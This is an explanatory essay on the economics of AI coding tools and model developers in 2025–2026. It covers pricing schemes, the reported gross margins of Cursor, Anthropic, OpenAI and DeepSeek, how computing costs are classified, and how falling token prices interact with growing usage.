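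A weekly limit is easier for the seller to adjust than a published price. Anthropic can raise the limit when it has spare computing capacity or wants to win customers from a competitor, and lower it when capacity is short, so customers can't easily tell how many tokens $20 will buy next month.

### Who pays when a task runs long

All these schemes divide the same risk, that a task will use far more tokens than anyone expected.

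| Pricing | Who pays for an unusually long task | Example in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat price with limits | The seller, until the customer reaches the limit | Claude Code on Pro and Max |
| Monthly fee with credits | The customer, whose credits run out sooner | Copilot, Cursor, paid modes at Replit |
| Billing by the token | The customer | Some Claude Enterprise seats |
| The customer's own API key | The customer, who pays the model developer directly | OpenAI models in Cursor |
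| Payment by result | The seller, including for failed attempts | A support bot paid per solved question |

Credits limit the seller's loss to the value of the allowance, and customers pay for the agent's mistakes. The Replit customer who paid $1.04 wanted to see how often the agent succeeded and failed, because Replit charges for both. Replit also bills for planning in its paid modes, even when the agent changes no code.

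When customers use their own API key, the code that links usage to an account with the model developer, they pay the developer for tokens directly. The seller can then earn ordinary software margins on what it charges for the editor. But it earns nothing on the tokens, and customers can see exactly what the tokens cost and may wonder what the editor's fee is for.

Payment by result is the most attractive arrangement for customers and the riskiest for the seller. In the earlier example, an agent's successful attempts cost $1 and its failures cost $3. If the company charges $10 per fixed bug and 60 percent of attempts succeed, each fix costs $3 and the margin is 70 percent. If a new customer's code is messier and only 40 percent succeed, each fix costs $5.50 and the margin drops to 45 percent. At 20 percent, each fix costs $13 and the company loses money. Payment by result suits a support bot,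 where an answer costs a few cents and a solved question may be worth a dollar or more. It suits long coding jobs much less well, unless the seller can tell in advance which ones will fail.

### What margins companies report

Private companies rarely publish gross margins, and most of the public figures are for Cursor. The figures come from leaks, investors and research firms, and they don't all measure the same thing.

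| Period | Cursor's gross margin | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | About −30% | Foundamental, a venture capital firm, cited by Tech Trenches |
| August 2025 | Negative | Dotan, from people who had seen the figures |
| Quarter to January 2026 | −23% | The Information |
| April 2026 | Recently positive | The Information |
| June 2026 | About −20% | Asplund, of the research firm Sacra |

Dotan (2025) reports in *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* that subscription software routinely earns margins of 70 to 80 percent, while Cursor's margin changed from week to week because the cost of serving its customers varied so much. The largest losses came from a subset of individual developers on subscriptions.

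The first estimate in the table appears in Tech Trenches' *The $50 Billion Utility*, which reports that Cursor was earning $500 million in annualised revenue while paying Anthropic $650 million, a margin of minus 30 percent. The calculation omits payments to other model developers, and including them would lower the margin further. The two figures may also cover different periods, which could change the result a lot because Cursor was growing so fast.

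The Information's figures probably come closest to Cursor's own accounts, but even accounts can mislead. According to The Information's *The Nuances of Cursor's Gross Margin*, some startups, including Cursor, record part of their inference spending as marketing. A company with $100 million of revenue and $123 million of direct costs has a gross margin of minus 23 percent. If $30 million of those costs went to free users and trials, recording that sum as marketing would raise the margin to 7 percent without reducing the company's spending. Accounting alone could therefore produce a swing of this size, though nothing public shows that it explains Cursor's improvement.

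In June, Asplund's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* put Cursor's margin at around minus 20 percent, two months after The Information had reported that it was positive. Asplund doesn't say what period the figure covers, and it may be the January quarter's margin, rounded. Cursor's annualised revenue was about $4 billion by June, so the difference between minus 20 percent and zero is $800 million a year.

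Investors raised Cursor's valuation from $2.5 billion in January 2025 to $29.3 billion later that year, but Au-Yeung (2025) reported in *Millions of Coders Love This AI Startup. Can It Last?* that the company was still losing money. A slightly positive gross margin would not be enough to produce an operating profit.

### Ways to improve the margin

Selling to businesses seems to have improved Cursor's margins. According to Sacra, most of its revenue used to come from individual developers paying $20 to $40 a month. Its enterprise contracts combine a fee per seat with usage charges, and Dotan's sources said these contracts had far better margins. Tech Trenches reports that enterprise accounts were profitable by spring 2026, while individual accounts still lost money. If Cursor earned a 40 percent margin on enterprise customers and lost 40 percent on individuals, it would break even once half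 its revenue came from enterprises, even if neither group became cheaper to serve.

Cursor's other big step was to launch its own coding model, Composer, in November 2025. At an urgent staff meeting on January 5, 2026, chief executive Michael Truell told employees that the company had to train its own models. In March a developer noticed an identifier in the software's responses showing that Composer was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. According to 鲍's *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, Cursor later said that it had done more than 85 percent of the work on Composer 2.5, released in May, and that the Kimi base was a small part of the final product.

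Running a model yourself moves the bill from Anthropic's invoice to your own GPUs, as Tech Trenches objects, but it also makes the bill much smaller. At API prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a request with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out costs $4.33 per million tokens. In SemiAnalysis' tests of the same kind of request, Kimi K2.5 cost 8 cents per million on a fully used Nvidia rack. At 25 percent utilisation that would be 32 cents. If GPU rents were also 2.6 times the level SemiAnalysis assumed, it would be about 83 cents, still less than a fifth of the API price.

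The comparison overstates what Cursor saves by running its own model, for two reasons. Coding agents mostly reread cached text, for which Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal input price or less, so the gap on real sessions is narrower. Programmers will also still want a stronger model for the hardest work, and Cursor has to buy that. Gross margin excludes the cost of training Composer, so it could improve while Cursor's total spending on AI went up.

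Prompt caching and more efficient agents also reduce model costs. In July 2026, Cursor tested old and new versions of a multi-agent system by having each build the SQLite database program from scratch. Lin (2026) reports in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* that better coordination gave similar quality at a much lower cost. This was Cursor's own test on a single project, and SQLite is unusually well documented, so savings on a customer's private code could be smaller.

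Who keeps such savings depends on how the company charges. A cheaper session adds to the seller's margin on a flat plan with limits, but on a credit plan that charges published API prices, it makes the customer's credits last longer. Price cuts by model developers have the same effect. When OpenAI cut the API price of its GPT-5.6 Luna model by 80 percent in July 2026, a Copilot subscriber's $10 of credits bought five times as much of it, and GitHub gained only if customers then left more of their credits unused. A company that wants to keep the savings from cheaper models has to charge for something other than tokens at cost.

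Companies have rarely raised prices openly. GitHub, Cursor and OpenAI all kept their best-known monthly prices, but GitHub and Cursor changed what the fee buys. For Copilot customers who used to run long sessions on premium requests, GitHub's June 2026 change was in effect a steep price rise.

### Buying from a competitor

Anthropic was already Cursor's most important supplier when it launched Claude Code in February 2025. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualised revenue had reached $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's. According to 鲍, employees called the relationship "weird". One said that Cursor had once brought in 40 to 50 percent of Anthropic's revenue, and Anthropic executives had privately described Claude Code as more of a research project than a major commercial product.

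IDC (2026), a market research firm, argued in June that this arrangement limits Cursor's margin however fast the company grows, because each additional task goes through the same expensive APIs. The supplier also has a cost advantage when it sells directly. If a programmer used $400 of tokens a month at API prices, and serving them cost Anthropic $200, Anthropic could sell that programmer a $200 subscription and break even. Cursor, paying the API price, would lose $200 on the same subscription. Volume discounts narrow the gap, but the supplier sets their size.

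A supplier can also stop selling to a customer. Anthropic cut off another coding startup, Windsurf, while Windsurf was negotiating its own sale. In August 2026, SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion in stock, and two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would end Cursor's access to its models, proposing November 12 as the last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company was not confident that SpaceX would respect OpenAI's terms of service, citing earlier breaches by Elon Musk's companies. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) describes the decision as a competitive move that strengthens OpenAI's own Codex. Developers can still use OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API keys.

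A buyer like Cursor can arguably protect its margins because it has alternatives. Truell said OpenAI's models made up only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic, according to Inzonex's *OpenAI cuts off Cursor after the SpaceX acquisition*, so losing them should do it little harm. Several developers sell strong coding models, open-weight models are good enough for much of the work, and a popular editor can steer its users from one model to another. If Cursor's margin did turn positive in spring 2026, it was still buying from both competitors at the time. But a "slightly positive" margin is far below 70 percent, and Cursor reached it partly by replacing its suppliers.

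Losing access to Anthropic's models would be a much harder test for Cursor, which would now face it as a SpaceX subsidiary. Cursor (2026) expects SpaceX's GPUs to let it offer more capable models at a lower cost. Its future margins will be weaker evidence of whether a company can profit from reselling a competitor's model, because SpaceX can set the price it charges Cursor for computing.

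## What margins do the model developers earn?

When Cursor pays Anthropic for tokens, its cost becomes Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic's gross margin in the first half of 2026 was about 85 percent or about 45 percent, depending on how much of its computing bill counts as the cost of serving customers.

### Which computing is a direct cost?

A model developer has to sort its GPU bill by purpose before it can report a gross margin. GPU time spent answering paying customers counts as cost of revenue, the accounting name for direct costs, and time spent training the next model counts as research. Several other uses could go in either category or in another one.

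Like Cursor, model developers must choose whether to count computing for free users as a direct cost or as marketing. Their staff also use a lot of tokens, because their engineers write much of their code with the company's own models. A company would normally charge that use to the department that incurred it, which is mostly research.

Cloud companies also sell developers' models to their own customers and keep part of the price. A developer can record the customer's full payment as revenue and the cloud company's share as an expense, which accountants call gross reporting. Under net reporting, it records only its own share as revenue. A developer that reports gross can put the cloud company's share in selling costs, where it doesn't reduce gross margin.

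The table shows an invented developer with $1,000 million in sales. Cloud companies make $200 million of those sales and keep $50 million. Each row adds one more item to the direct costs.

| What the company counts as a direct cost | Total | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for paying customers ($200m), support and payment fees ($30m) | $230m | 77% |
| + cloud companies' share ($50m) | $280m | 72% |
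| + computing for free users ($100m) | $380m | 62% |
| + computing for staff ($50m) | $430m | 57% |
| + computing for research and training ($250m) | $680m | 32% |

The company also spends $300 million on salaries, marketing and administration, so it has an operating profit of $20 million in every row.

Some GPU costs have no obvious right category, because the same GPUs both serve customers and train models. Suppose a developer rents GPUs around the clock, serves customers for twelve hours a day and trains models for the other twelve. Half the rent is then a research cost. If the developer stopped training and left the GPUs idle at night, all the rent would become a cost of serving customers, and the direct cost would double with no increase in output. A developer that does a lot of research therefore has a better gross margin than one with the same customers and GPUs but no research. The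 saving is real, but it would disappear if the developer cut its research and still had to pay for the GPUs.

### Anthropic's computing bill

Anthropic reports "compute and infrastructure" as a single expense and publishes the ratio of revenue to that expense, which it calls compute efficiency. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the first-half totals, Sacra's *Anthropic* gives the third-quarter totals, and Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) gives the earlier ratios. Some of the quarterly figures below are calculated by subtracting or dividing those numbers.

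| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.4bn | $2.0bn | $0.68 | Loss |
| October–December 2025 | $2.0bn | $3.0bn | $0.69 | Loss |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $1.40 | −$1.67bn |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 | +$0.97bn |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $1.72 | −$0.57bn |

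Anthropic made a profit in only one of its last seven quarters, the spring quarter, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Its revenue had grown by $6.8 billion in three months, while its computing costs had grown by only about $2.2 billion.

The computing line includes research. Sacra warns that the ratio isn't a gross margin because it covers spending beyond customer requests. Kahn separately reports a cost of revenue of $2.4 billion in the first half. Even if all of that was computing, it would be only 27 percent of the $8.9 billion computing line, so at least $6.5 billion must have gone to training, experiments, staff use and perhaps free users. Kahn also gives $9.7 billion as the cost of computing for research, but that is more than the entire computing line, so it is probably Anthropic's total research and development expense, including salaries.

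Anthropic's gross margin in the first half was 85 percent, on revenue of $16.3 billion and direct costs of $2.4 billion. This is almost certainly the figure in the title of Palazzolo's newsletter in The Information, *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. If all computing costs were counted as direct costs, the margin would be 45 percent. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, had used data on Anthropic's computing to estimate a gross margin of about 44 percent for the second quarter. PitchBook probably treated nearly all of that computing as the cost of serving customers because no breakdown had been published.

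### Is 85 percent believable?

The gross margin rose very quickly. Kahn reports that cost of revenue grew 135 percent in a year, which implies it was about $1.0 billion in the first half of 2025. Revenue in that half was $1.16 billion, so the gross margin was only about 12 percent. Revenue grew fourteenfold over the same year, so the direct cost of each dollar of revenue fell from 88 cents to 15.

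Figures for the whole of 2025 fall in between. The research group Epoch AI used The Information's reporting to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training that year. Anthropic's total computing bill was about $7.3 billion, which left about $3.2 billion for serving customers and other uses. With revenue of $4.6 billion, that would mean a gross margin of at least 29 percent.

A sixfold fall in direct cost per dollar of revenue is roughly what better software and newer chips can achieve together. Better software alone seems to have cut the cost per token on Nvidia's GB200 racks three- to fivefold in about a year. Anthropic's growth probably helped too, since more customers fill more of the GPUs the company has already reserved.

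The level also looks plausible given what comparable models cost to run. On the requests used earlier to compare Cursor's options, the API price came to $4.33 per million tokens, while Kimi K2.5 cost between 32 and 83 cents to run. If one of Anthropic's mid-priced models costs about as much to run, its margin would be between 81 and 93 percent. This is only a rough check, because Anthropic doesn't publish the size of its models.

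The 85 percent margin still depends on how Anthropic sorts its costs. At first-half revenue, moving $1 billion from another line into cost of revenue would lower the margin by about six points. Two candidates are computing for free users and the share of sales that cloud companies keep. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, notes that Anthropic reports its sales through cloud marketplaces gross, so its revenue includes money that Amazon, Google or Microsoft keeps. Before the filing, Futurum Group had warned investors in *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* that gross reporting makes Anthropic's revenue hard to compare with that of most public software companies.

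### The third quarter

In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its computing costs rose by $4.3 billion, about 80% of the added revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that total operating expenses rose from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion.

Anthropic attributes its $567 million operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term computing and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. If the same computing had cost 12 percent less under long-term contracts, the company would have roughly broken even with the donation charges included. Anthropic hasn't disclosed the actual price difference between short-term and long-term computing.

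The gross margin for the quarter depends on how Anthropic used the short-term GPUs. If all $5.0 billion went to serving customers, the gross margin was at most about 70 percent. If Anthropic used them for training, it could have stayed near 85 percent. A company that is short of GPUs might also serve customers on its own long-term capacity and run research on the rented chips, or the reverse. The split between serving and research costs then depends on which chips did which job that month, although the total bill is the same.

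Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which excludes the donation charges and share-based pay. It fell from 19 percent in the second quarter to 15 percent in the third, although adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion. The donation charges may not recur, but excluding share-based pay is harder to defend, because employees would probably want more cash without the shares.

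Price reductions and discounts also cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between the two quarters, but they explain little of the drop in margin. With the $600 million added back, computing would have taken 56 percent of revenue instead of the reported 58 percent, compared with 48 percent in the second quarter.

### Large losses on paper

Anthropic's net loss for the first nine months of 2026 was $104 billion, about 80 times its operating loss of $1.26 billion. About $94 billion of the net loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments, which are loans and investment contracts that can turn into shares. When Anthropic's valuation rises, those shares become more valuable, and accounting rules make the company record the increase as an expense, even though it pays no cash. The holders record a gain. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, quotes Amazon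 attributing a $12.3 billion increase in one quarter mainly to its preferred stock in Anthropic.

Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the nine months, according to Sacra, after using $2 billion in the same period a year earlier. Cash flow was positive despite the operating loss partly because some expenses, such as employees' shares and the donation charges, need no cash. Cash flow can also exceed profit for a while when customers pay in advance or suppliers bill later.

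Anthropic also spends little on equipment up front, because the companies it rents from buy most of the chips. Tully found $482 million of capital spending in the first half, which left free cash flow (operating cash flow minus capital spending) at about $3.45 billion. Capital spending will probably rise, since Anthropic now plans to buy some of its own chips for dedicated data centres.

### OpenAI

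OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus like Anthropic's. Its audited accounts for 2025, which the press reported in June 2026, showed revenue of $13.07 billion and total costs of about $34 billion, or about $2.60 for every dollar of revenue. Its operating loss was about $21 billion. Its net loss was roughly $40 billion larger than its operating loss, according to Cape Fear Advisors, mostly because of the same kind of revaluation as at Anthropic.

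Close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, which is OpenAI's largest computing supplier and also a shareholder. OpenAI paid Microsoft more than it received from its own customers. Microsoft received 81 percent of what OpenAI counted as cost of revenue.

OpenAI's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, is much lower than Anthropic's. It was 39 percent in the first quarter of 2026, up from 33 percent a year earlier, according to documents OpenAI gave to shareholders.

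The Information reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's "compute margin" had reached about 70 percent that October, up from 52 percent at the end of 2024. Unlike the 39 percent figure, compute margin subtracts only the cost of running models for paying users. The gap between the two figures could include computing for free users, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, and support and payment fees. OpenAI's costs may also have risen between October and the first quarter.

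Free users matter much more to OpenAI than to Anthropic. Sacra puts ChatGPT's audience at more than a billion people a week in August 2026, and most of them pay nothing. Anthropic gets about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses that pay for what they use. If both companies counted every free user's tokens as a direct cost, OpenAI's margin would probably fall more than Anthropic's. OpenAI has begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans. If they succeed, the computing used to serve free users will bring in revenue and look more like an ordinary cost of sales.

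### DeepSeek's theoretical profit

In its early-2025 account of one day's service, DeepSeek also published the number of tokens it had processed and the income it would have earned if every token had sold at R1's list price. The calculation is easy to repeat:

| | Tokens in 24 hours | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input read from the cache | 342 billion | $0.14 | $47,900 |
| New input | 266 billion | $0.55 | $146,300 |
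| Output | 168 billion | $2.19 | $367,900 |
| Total | | | $562,100 |

DeepSeek's own total was $562,027, and the small difference comes from rounding the token counts. For the cost, it assumed a rent of $2 per GPU-hour:

226.75 servers × 8 GPUs × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

DeepSeek described the result as a profit of 545 percent, which is a percentage of cost. The gross margin, which is a percentage of revenue, is 84.5 percent. If DeepSeek had paid for its peak of 278 servers all day, the cost would have been about $106,800 and the margin 81 percent.

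DeepSeek's actual income was much lower than the table shows. The company explained that it charged less for V3, its general-purpose model, than for R1, offered its website and app for free, and gave API customers large discounts at night. The table counts all of these tokens at R1's full price.

V3's list prices at the time were 7 cents per million tokens for cached input, 27 cents for new input and $1.10 for output. If every token had sold at those prices, revenue would have been about $280,600 and the margin 69 percent. Free use affects the margin more. To cover the rent, customers would have had to pay for 31 percent of the tokens at V3's prices or 15.5 percent at R1's. DeepSeek didn't publish the share that customers paid for, so it could have made a large profit that day or lost money.

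DeepSeek's margin is almost the same as Anthropic's 85 percent, but the two companies measure different things. Anthropic's revenue is what customers owe it, and it records part of its computing costs under other expenses. DeepSeek counts the cost of GPUs for all its users, including free ones, but its revenue is hypothetical. Neither calculation includes training costs.

DeepSeek's figures show that a well-run service can produce tokens for far less than a low list price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1 when OpenAI was charging $60 for o1, its competing reasoning model.

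### The argument over whether serving makes money

Ed Zitron, a technology writer and persistent critic of the industry, has argued that AI companies lose money on running their models as well as on training them. In November 2025 he published leaked figures for what OpenAI paid Microsoft. According to these figures, OpenAI spent $8.67 billion on inference on Microsoft's cloud in the first nine months of 2025, including $5.02 billion in the first half, and Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue was about $866 million. If that share was 20 percent, as the press reported, OpenAI's revenue was about $4.3 billion, or half of what it spent on inference.

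The audited accounts rule out that revenue figure. To reach $13.07 billion for the year, OpenAI would have needed $8.7 billion in the last quarter, twice as much as in the previous nine months combined. The $866 million was more likely a net payment. Microsoft also owed OpenAI part of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models, and the two sums would partly cancel.

If OpenAI spent as much on inference in the last quarter of 2025 as in the third, its inference bill for the year was about $12.3 billion, or 94 percent of its revenue. This could be consistent with the reported gross margin of 33 percent if OpenAI left part of the bill out of its cost of revenue. If the margin was about a third for the whole year, cost of revenue was about $8.8 billion, roughly $3.5 billion less than the inference bill. The difference could be computing for free users and staff, recorded under marketing or research.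 In that case, running the models would have used up nearly all of OpenAI's revenue, as Zitron claims, even though paying customers more than covered their own costs, as OpenAI says.

Writers who defend the industry's finances mostly point to Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the company is profitable, citing $3.9 billion of cash from operations in the first half. He also notes that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion, so it has used only about $10 billion of outside money since it began. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, is also impressed but more cautious, because Anthropic made its computing commitments on the assumption that revenue will keep growing quickly. He thinks demand may be near saturation or may keep growing exponentially, and that the slower third quarter doesn't show which.

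Much of the disagreement comes from using "profitable" for different tests. The accounts answer each of them fairly clearly for the two largest developers:

| Did revenue cover… | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| serving the customers who pay? | Yes, with about 85% left over in the first half of 2026 | Yes, with 39% left over in the first quarter of 2026 |
| all computing, including research? | Yes in each quarter of 2026, no in 2025 | Almost certainly not in 2025 |
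| all operating costs? | Only in the second quarter of 2026 | No in 2025 |

The claim that every answer loses money is therefore wrong for Anthropic, however it classifies its costs. Even in the third quarter, with all research computing counted as a cost of serving, Anthropic had 42 percent of its revenue left. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI, because its margin depends on where it records the cost of computing for free users.

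Anthropic's first-half figures make it unlikely that its subscriptions lose money overall, although critics also say that flat subscriptions do, and point to cases such as the Claude Code subscriber who used tens of thousands of dollars of tokens on a $200 plan. Kahn reports that about $13.1 billion of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses paying by use, which leaves about $3.2 billion, mostly from subscriptions. Even if subscribers had caused all of Anthropic's $2.4 billion cost of revenue, subscriptions would still have had a gross margin of about 25 percent. They could be losing money only if Anthropic records a large part of their computing costs elsewhere, for example as marketing.

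The critics' best argument is that training isn't a one-off investment, because a developer that stopped training new models would soon lose customers to a competitor with a better one. On that view, the cost of training should be counted with the cost of serving, and the 45 percent margin is the right one for Anthropic. The accounts can't settle this, since they show what the company spent on research but not how much it could cut before customers left. Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter, which Mowshowitz attributes partly to its models being weaker than its rivals' for a time. If he is right, one mediocre generation of models slowed the company's growth, and Anthropic has little room to save on training.

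## Do cheaper tokens raise margins, or pay for bigger models?

A developer whose computing gets cheaper can keep the savings as margin, lower its prices, or spend them on larger models and longer reasoning. Published price figures seem to conflict on which of these has happened, largely because some track the price of a fixed level of ability and others track the price of the best model on sale. Since 2023 the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen sharply, while the price of the best model has fallen and then risen. Customers have also used so many more tokens that their total bills can rise even when each token costs less.

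### The price of a fixed level of ability

Researchers track the price of a given level of performance by picking a benchmark score and finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Epoch AI did this for 2023 to early 2025. GPT-4, which cost about $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, scored 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In December 2024, Microsoft's small Phi 4 model scored 53 percent and cost 12 cents per million tokens. Epoch estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on this exam fell 40-fold a year. For other exams and scores, the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year.

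Epoch's newer study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), measures cost per question, so it also accounts for how much a model writes. It found that OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents per question in January 2025 to score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, about 725 times less. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, the cost of a given score fell about 13-fold a year. The decline was fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 66 percent a quarter, and had slowed to 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers can charge a premium for a new ability only briefly, before competitors catch up.

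Other such estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a 5- to 10-fold fall per year, and CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* found about a 30-fold fall in the year to August 2026.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, an Oxford Internet Institute study, Zhu (2026) found that prices fell much more slowly, by about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95 percent interval of 10 to 59 percent. Zhu's index covers the full range of models with a posted price and benchmark scores, not just the cheapest one at each score. It combines each model's benchmark scores into one capability number, then estimates how the price of a given capability changed from month to month.

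Zhu also tracked each model's own list price and found that it fell only 7 percent a year. Developers rarely change a model's price and instead release a better model at a similar price, so the price of a given level of ability drops in steps. Half of the index's total movement came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 mini joined it. The index didn't fall from January to July 2026.

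All of these estimates would be too high if benchmark questions had leaked into training data, because a small model that has seen the questions looks like a cheap way to reach the score. Six of the nine main benchmarks that Zhu could test showed signs of leakage. Removing those six roughly halved the estimated rate of decline under two of the three statistical methods.

A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for part of the fall in prices. Investor money is probably not the main reason prices fell, because OpenAI and Anthropic both had positive gross margins in early 2026.

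### The price of the best model

The table shows what OpenAI charged for its leading general-purpose model at various dates. Each price is an average of the input and output token prices, weighted 3:1 toward input, which reproduces Epoch's figures.

| Model | Date | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | $7.50 |
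| GPT-4o | August 2024 | $4.38 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | $11.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Late 2026 | $20.00 |

The price fell by nearly 90 percent in 17 months and then more than quadrupled. The table leaves out o1, the reasoning model that cost $60 per million output tokens in early 2025, so the low point in 2024 partly reflects OpenAI's decision to sell its most capable model separately. The price of Anthropic's strongest widely available model fell from $30 in March 2024 (Claude 3 Opus) to $16 (Claude Fable 5.2). Zhu's average list price, which covers all the benchmarked models on sale, rose by about 7 percent a year.

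A model with a higher token price can do a job for less if it uses fewer tokens. In a study of how long high inference costs last, Epoch AI compared the cost of scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, with two models. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025. GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the total cost. Each GPT-5.2 token must therefore have cost almost three times as much.

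### More tokens and bigger bills

Google said it processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in spring 2024, 480 trillion a year later and more than 1,300 trillion by October 2025. These totals include free features such as the summaries above search results, so they don't show how much customers pay for.

Usage by paying customers can be estimated from revenue and price. *Enterprise token prices fell from about $10 to $2.50 per million* (Noren, 2026) cites data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending, showing that the average price its customers paid for tokens fell by three-quarters in a year. Anthropic's revenue grew fourteenfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. It would have sold about fourteen times as many tokens if its average price had stayed the same, or about 56 times as many if its price fell as much as Ramp's average.

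A company's bill can grow while token prices fall. Suppose the online store's support bot answers 100,000 questions a month at 1,300 tokens each. A year later, the store has replaced it with an agent that looks up orders, checks stock and prepares refunds, and uses 26,000 tokens per question.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per month | 130 million | 2.6 billion |
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $2.50 |
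| The store's monthly bill | $1,300 | $6,500 |
| Developer's cost per million tokens | $4 | $1 |
| Developer's gross margin | 60% | 60% |
| Developer's gross profit | $780 | $3,900 |

The store pays five times as much although each token costs a quarter as much. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. CatalystNeuro uses it to explain why spending on AI rises as AI gets cheaper. Total spending rises only if use grows by a bigger factor than the price falls, which in this example means more than fourfold.

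The developer passes on its whole cost saving and earns five times as much gross profit as before, at the same margin. If it had kept the price at $10, its margin on each token would have been 90 percent, but the store might never have built the agent.

*The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter, reported in October 2026 that the number of people using AI almost daily had more than doubled and that OpenAI's own spending on coding agents was rising rapidly (Stewart, 2026).

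### Do customers want the newest model?

Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, finds that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models six months old or less. He concludes that new models seem to set off its growth.

The figure is strong evidence that customers switch quickly, but weak evidence that they pay more for better models. Anthropic released Fable 5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 between June and July 2026, and had replaced most of its range again by October. A customer who stayed in the same price tier would still count towards the 80 percent. Some upgrades were also cheaper. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, 20 percent less than its predecessor. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Puts Typical Token-Billed Claude Opus 5.5 Savings at 40%* (2026), Anthropic expects typical customers to save 40 percent, so the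 rest of the saving must come from using fewer tokens or a larger share of cheaper ones.

Training costs are harder to recover when a model sells for only a short time. If a model earns most of its revenue in its first six months, the developer has to recover the training cost in that time or rely on the next model to recover it.

PitchBook argued before Anthropic's filing that a benchmark lead has a half-life of only six to 12 months, while supplier switching costs last longer. Many companies have built Claude Code into the systems that test and release their software, and they don't have to redo that work when the model changes. If PitchBook is right, many customers are loyal to the tool and adopt Anthropic's newest model because the tool offers it.

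Customers also have more substitutes than before. Arena rates models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In March 2026, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points, OpenAI's had 1,481, and DeepSeek's had 1,424 (Stanford HAI, 2026). Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's answer to OpenAI's about 53 percent of the time and to DeepSeek's about 61 percent of the time. These votes mostly concern chat, and the gaps may be much wider on long coding tasks.

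Open-weight models are also 81 percent cheaper than closed models, and the gap has been fairly stable, according to a price tracker described in *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks this threatens the leading developers less than it seems to, because their models are also getting cheaper at every level of ability. But the price of Luna, his example of a cheap model from a leading developer, fell 80 percent in July, when open-weight models were putting pressure on OpenAI. That pressure may be part of the reason the price fell.

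### The price cuts of 2026

Willison (2026) quotes the prices OpenAI announced on June 26 for the three GPT-5.6 models. On July 30, about three weeks after the general launch, OpenAI cut the prices of two of them.

| Model | Launch price (input / output) | Price from July 30 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (largest) | $5 / $30 | $5 / $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.50 / $15 | $2 / $12 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (smallest) | $1 / $6 | $0.20 / $1.20 |

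OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to more efficient models and serving software. It says code Sol wrote helped reduce the cost of serving the model by 20 percent, and Sol's experiments improved the efficiency of token generation by more than 15 percent. Even if both gains applied in full to Luna, they would lower its cost by only about 30 percent.

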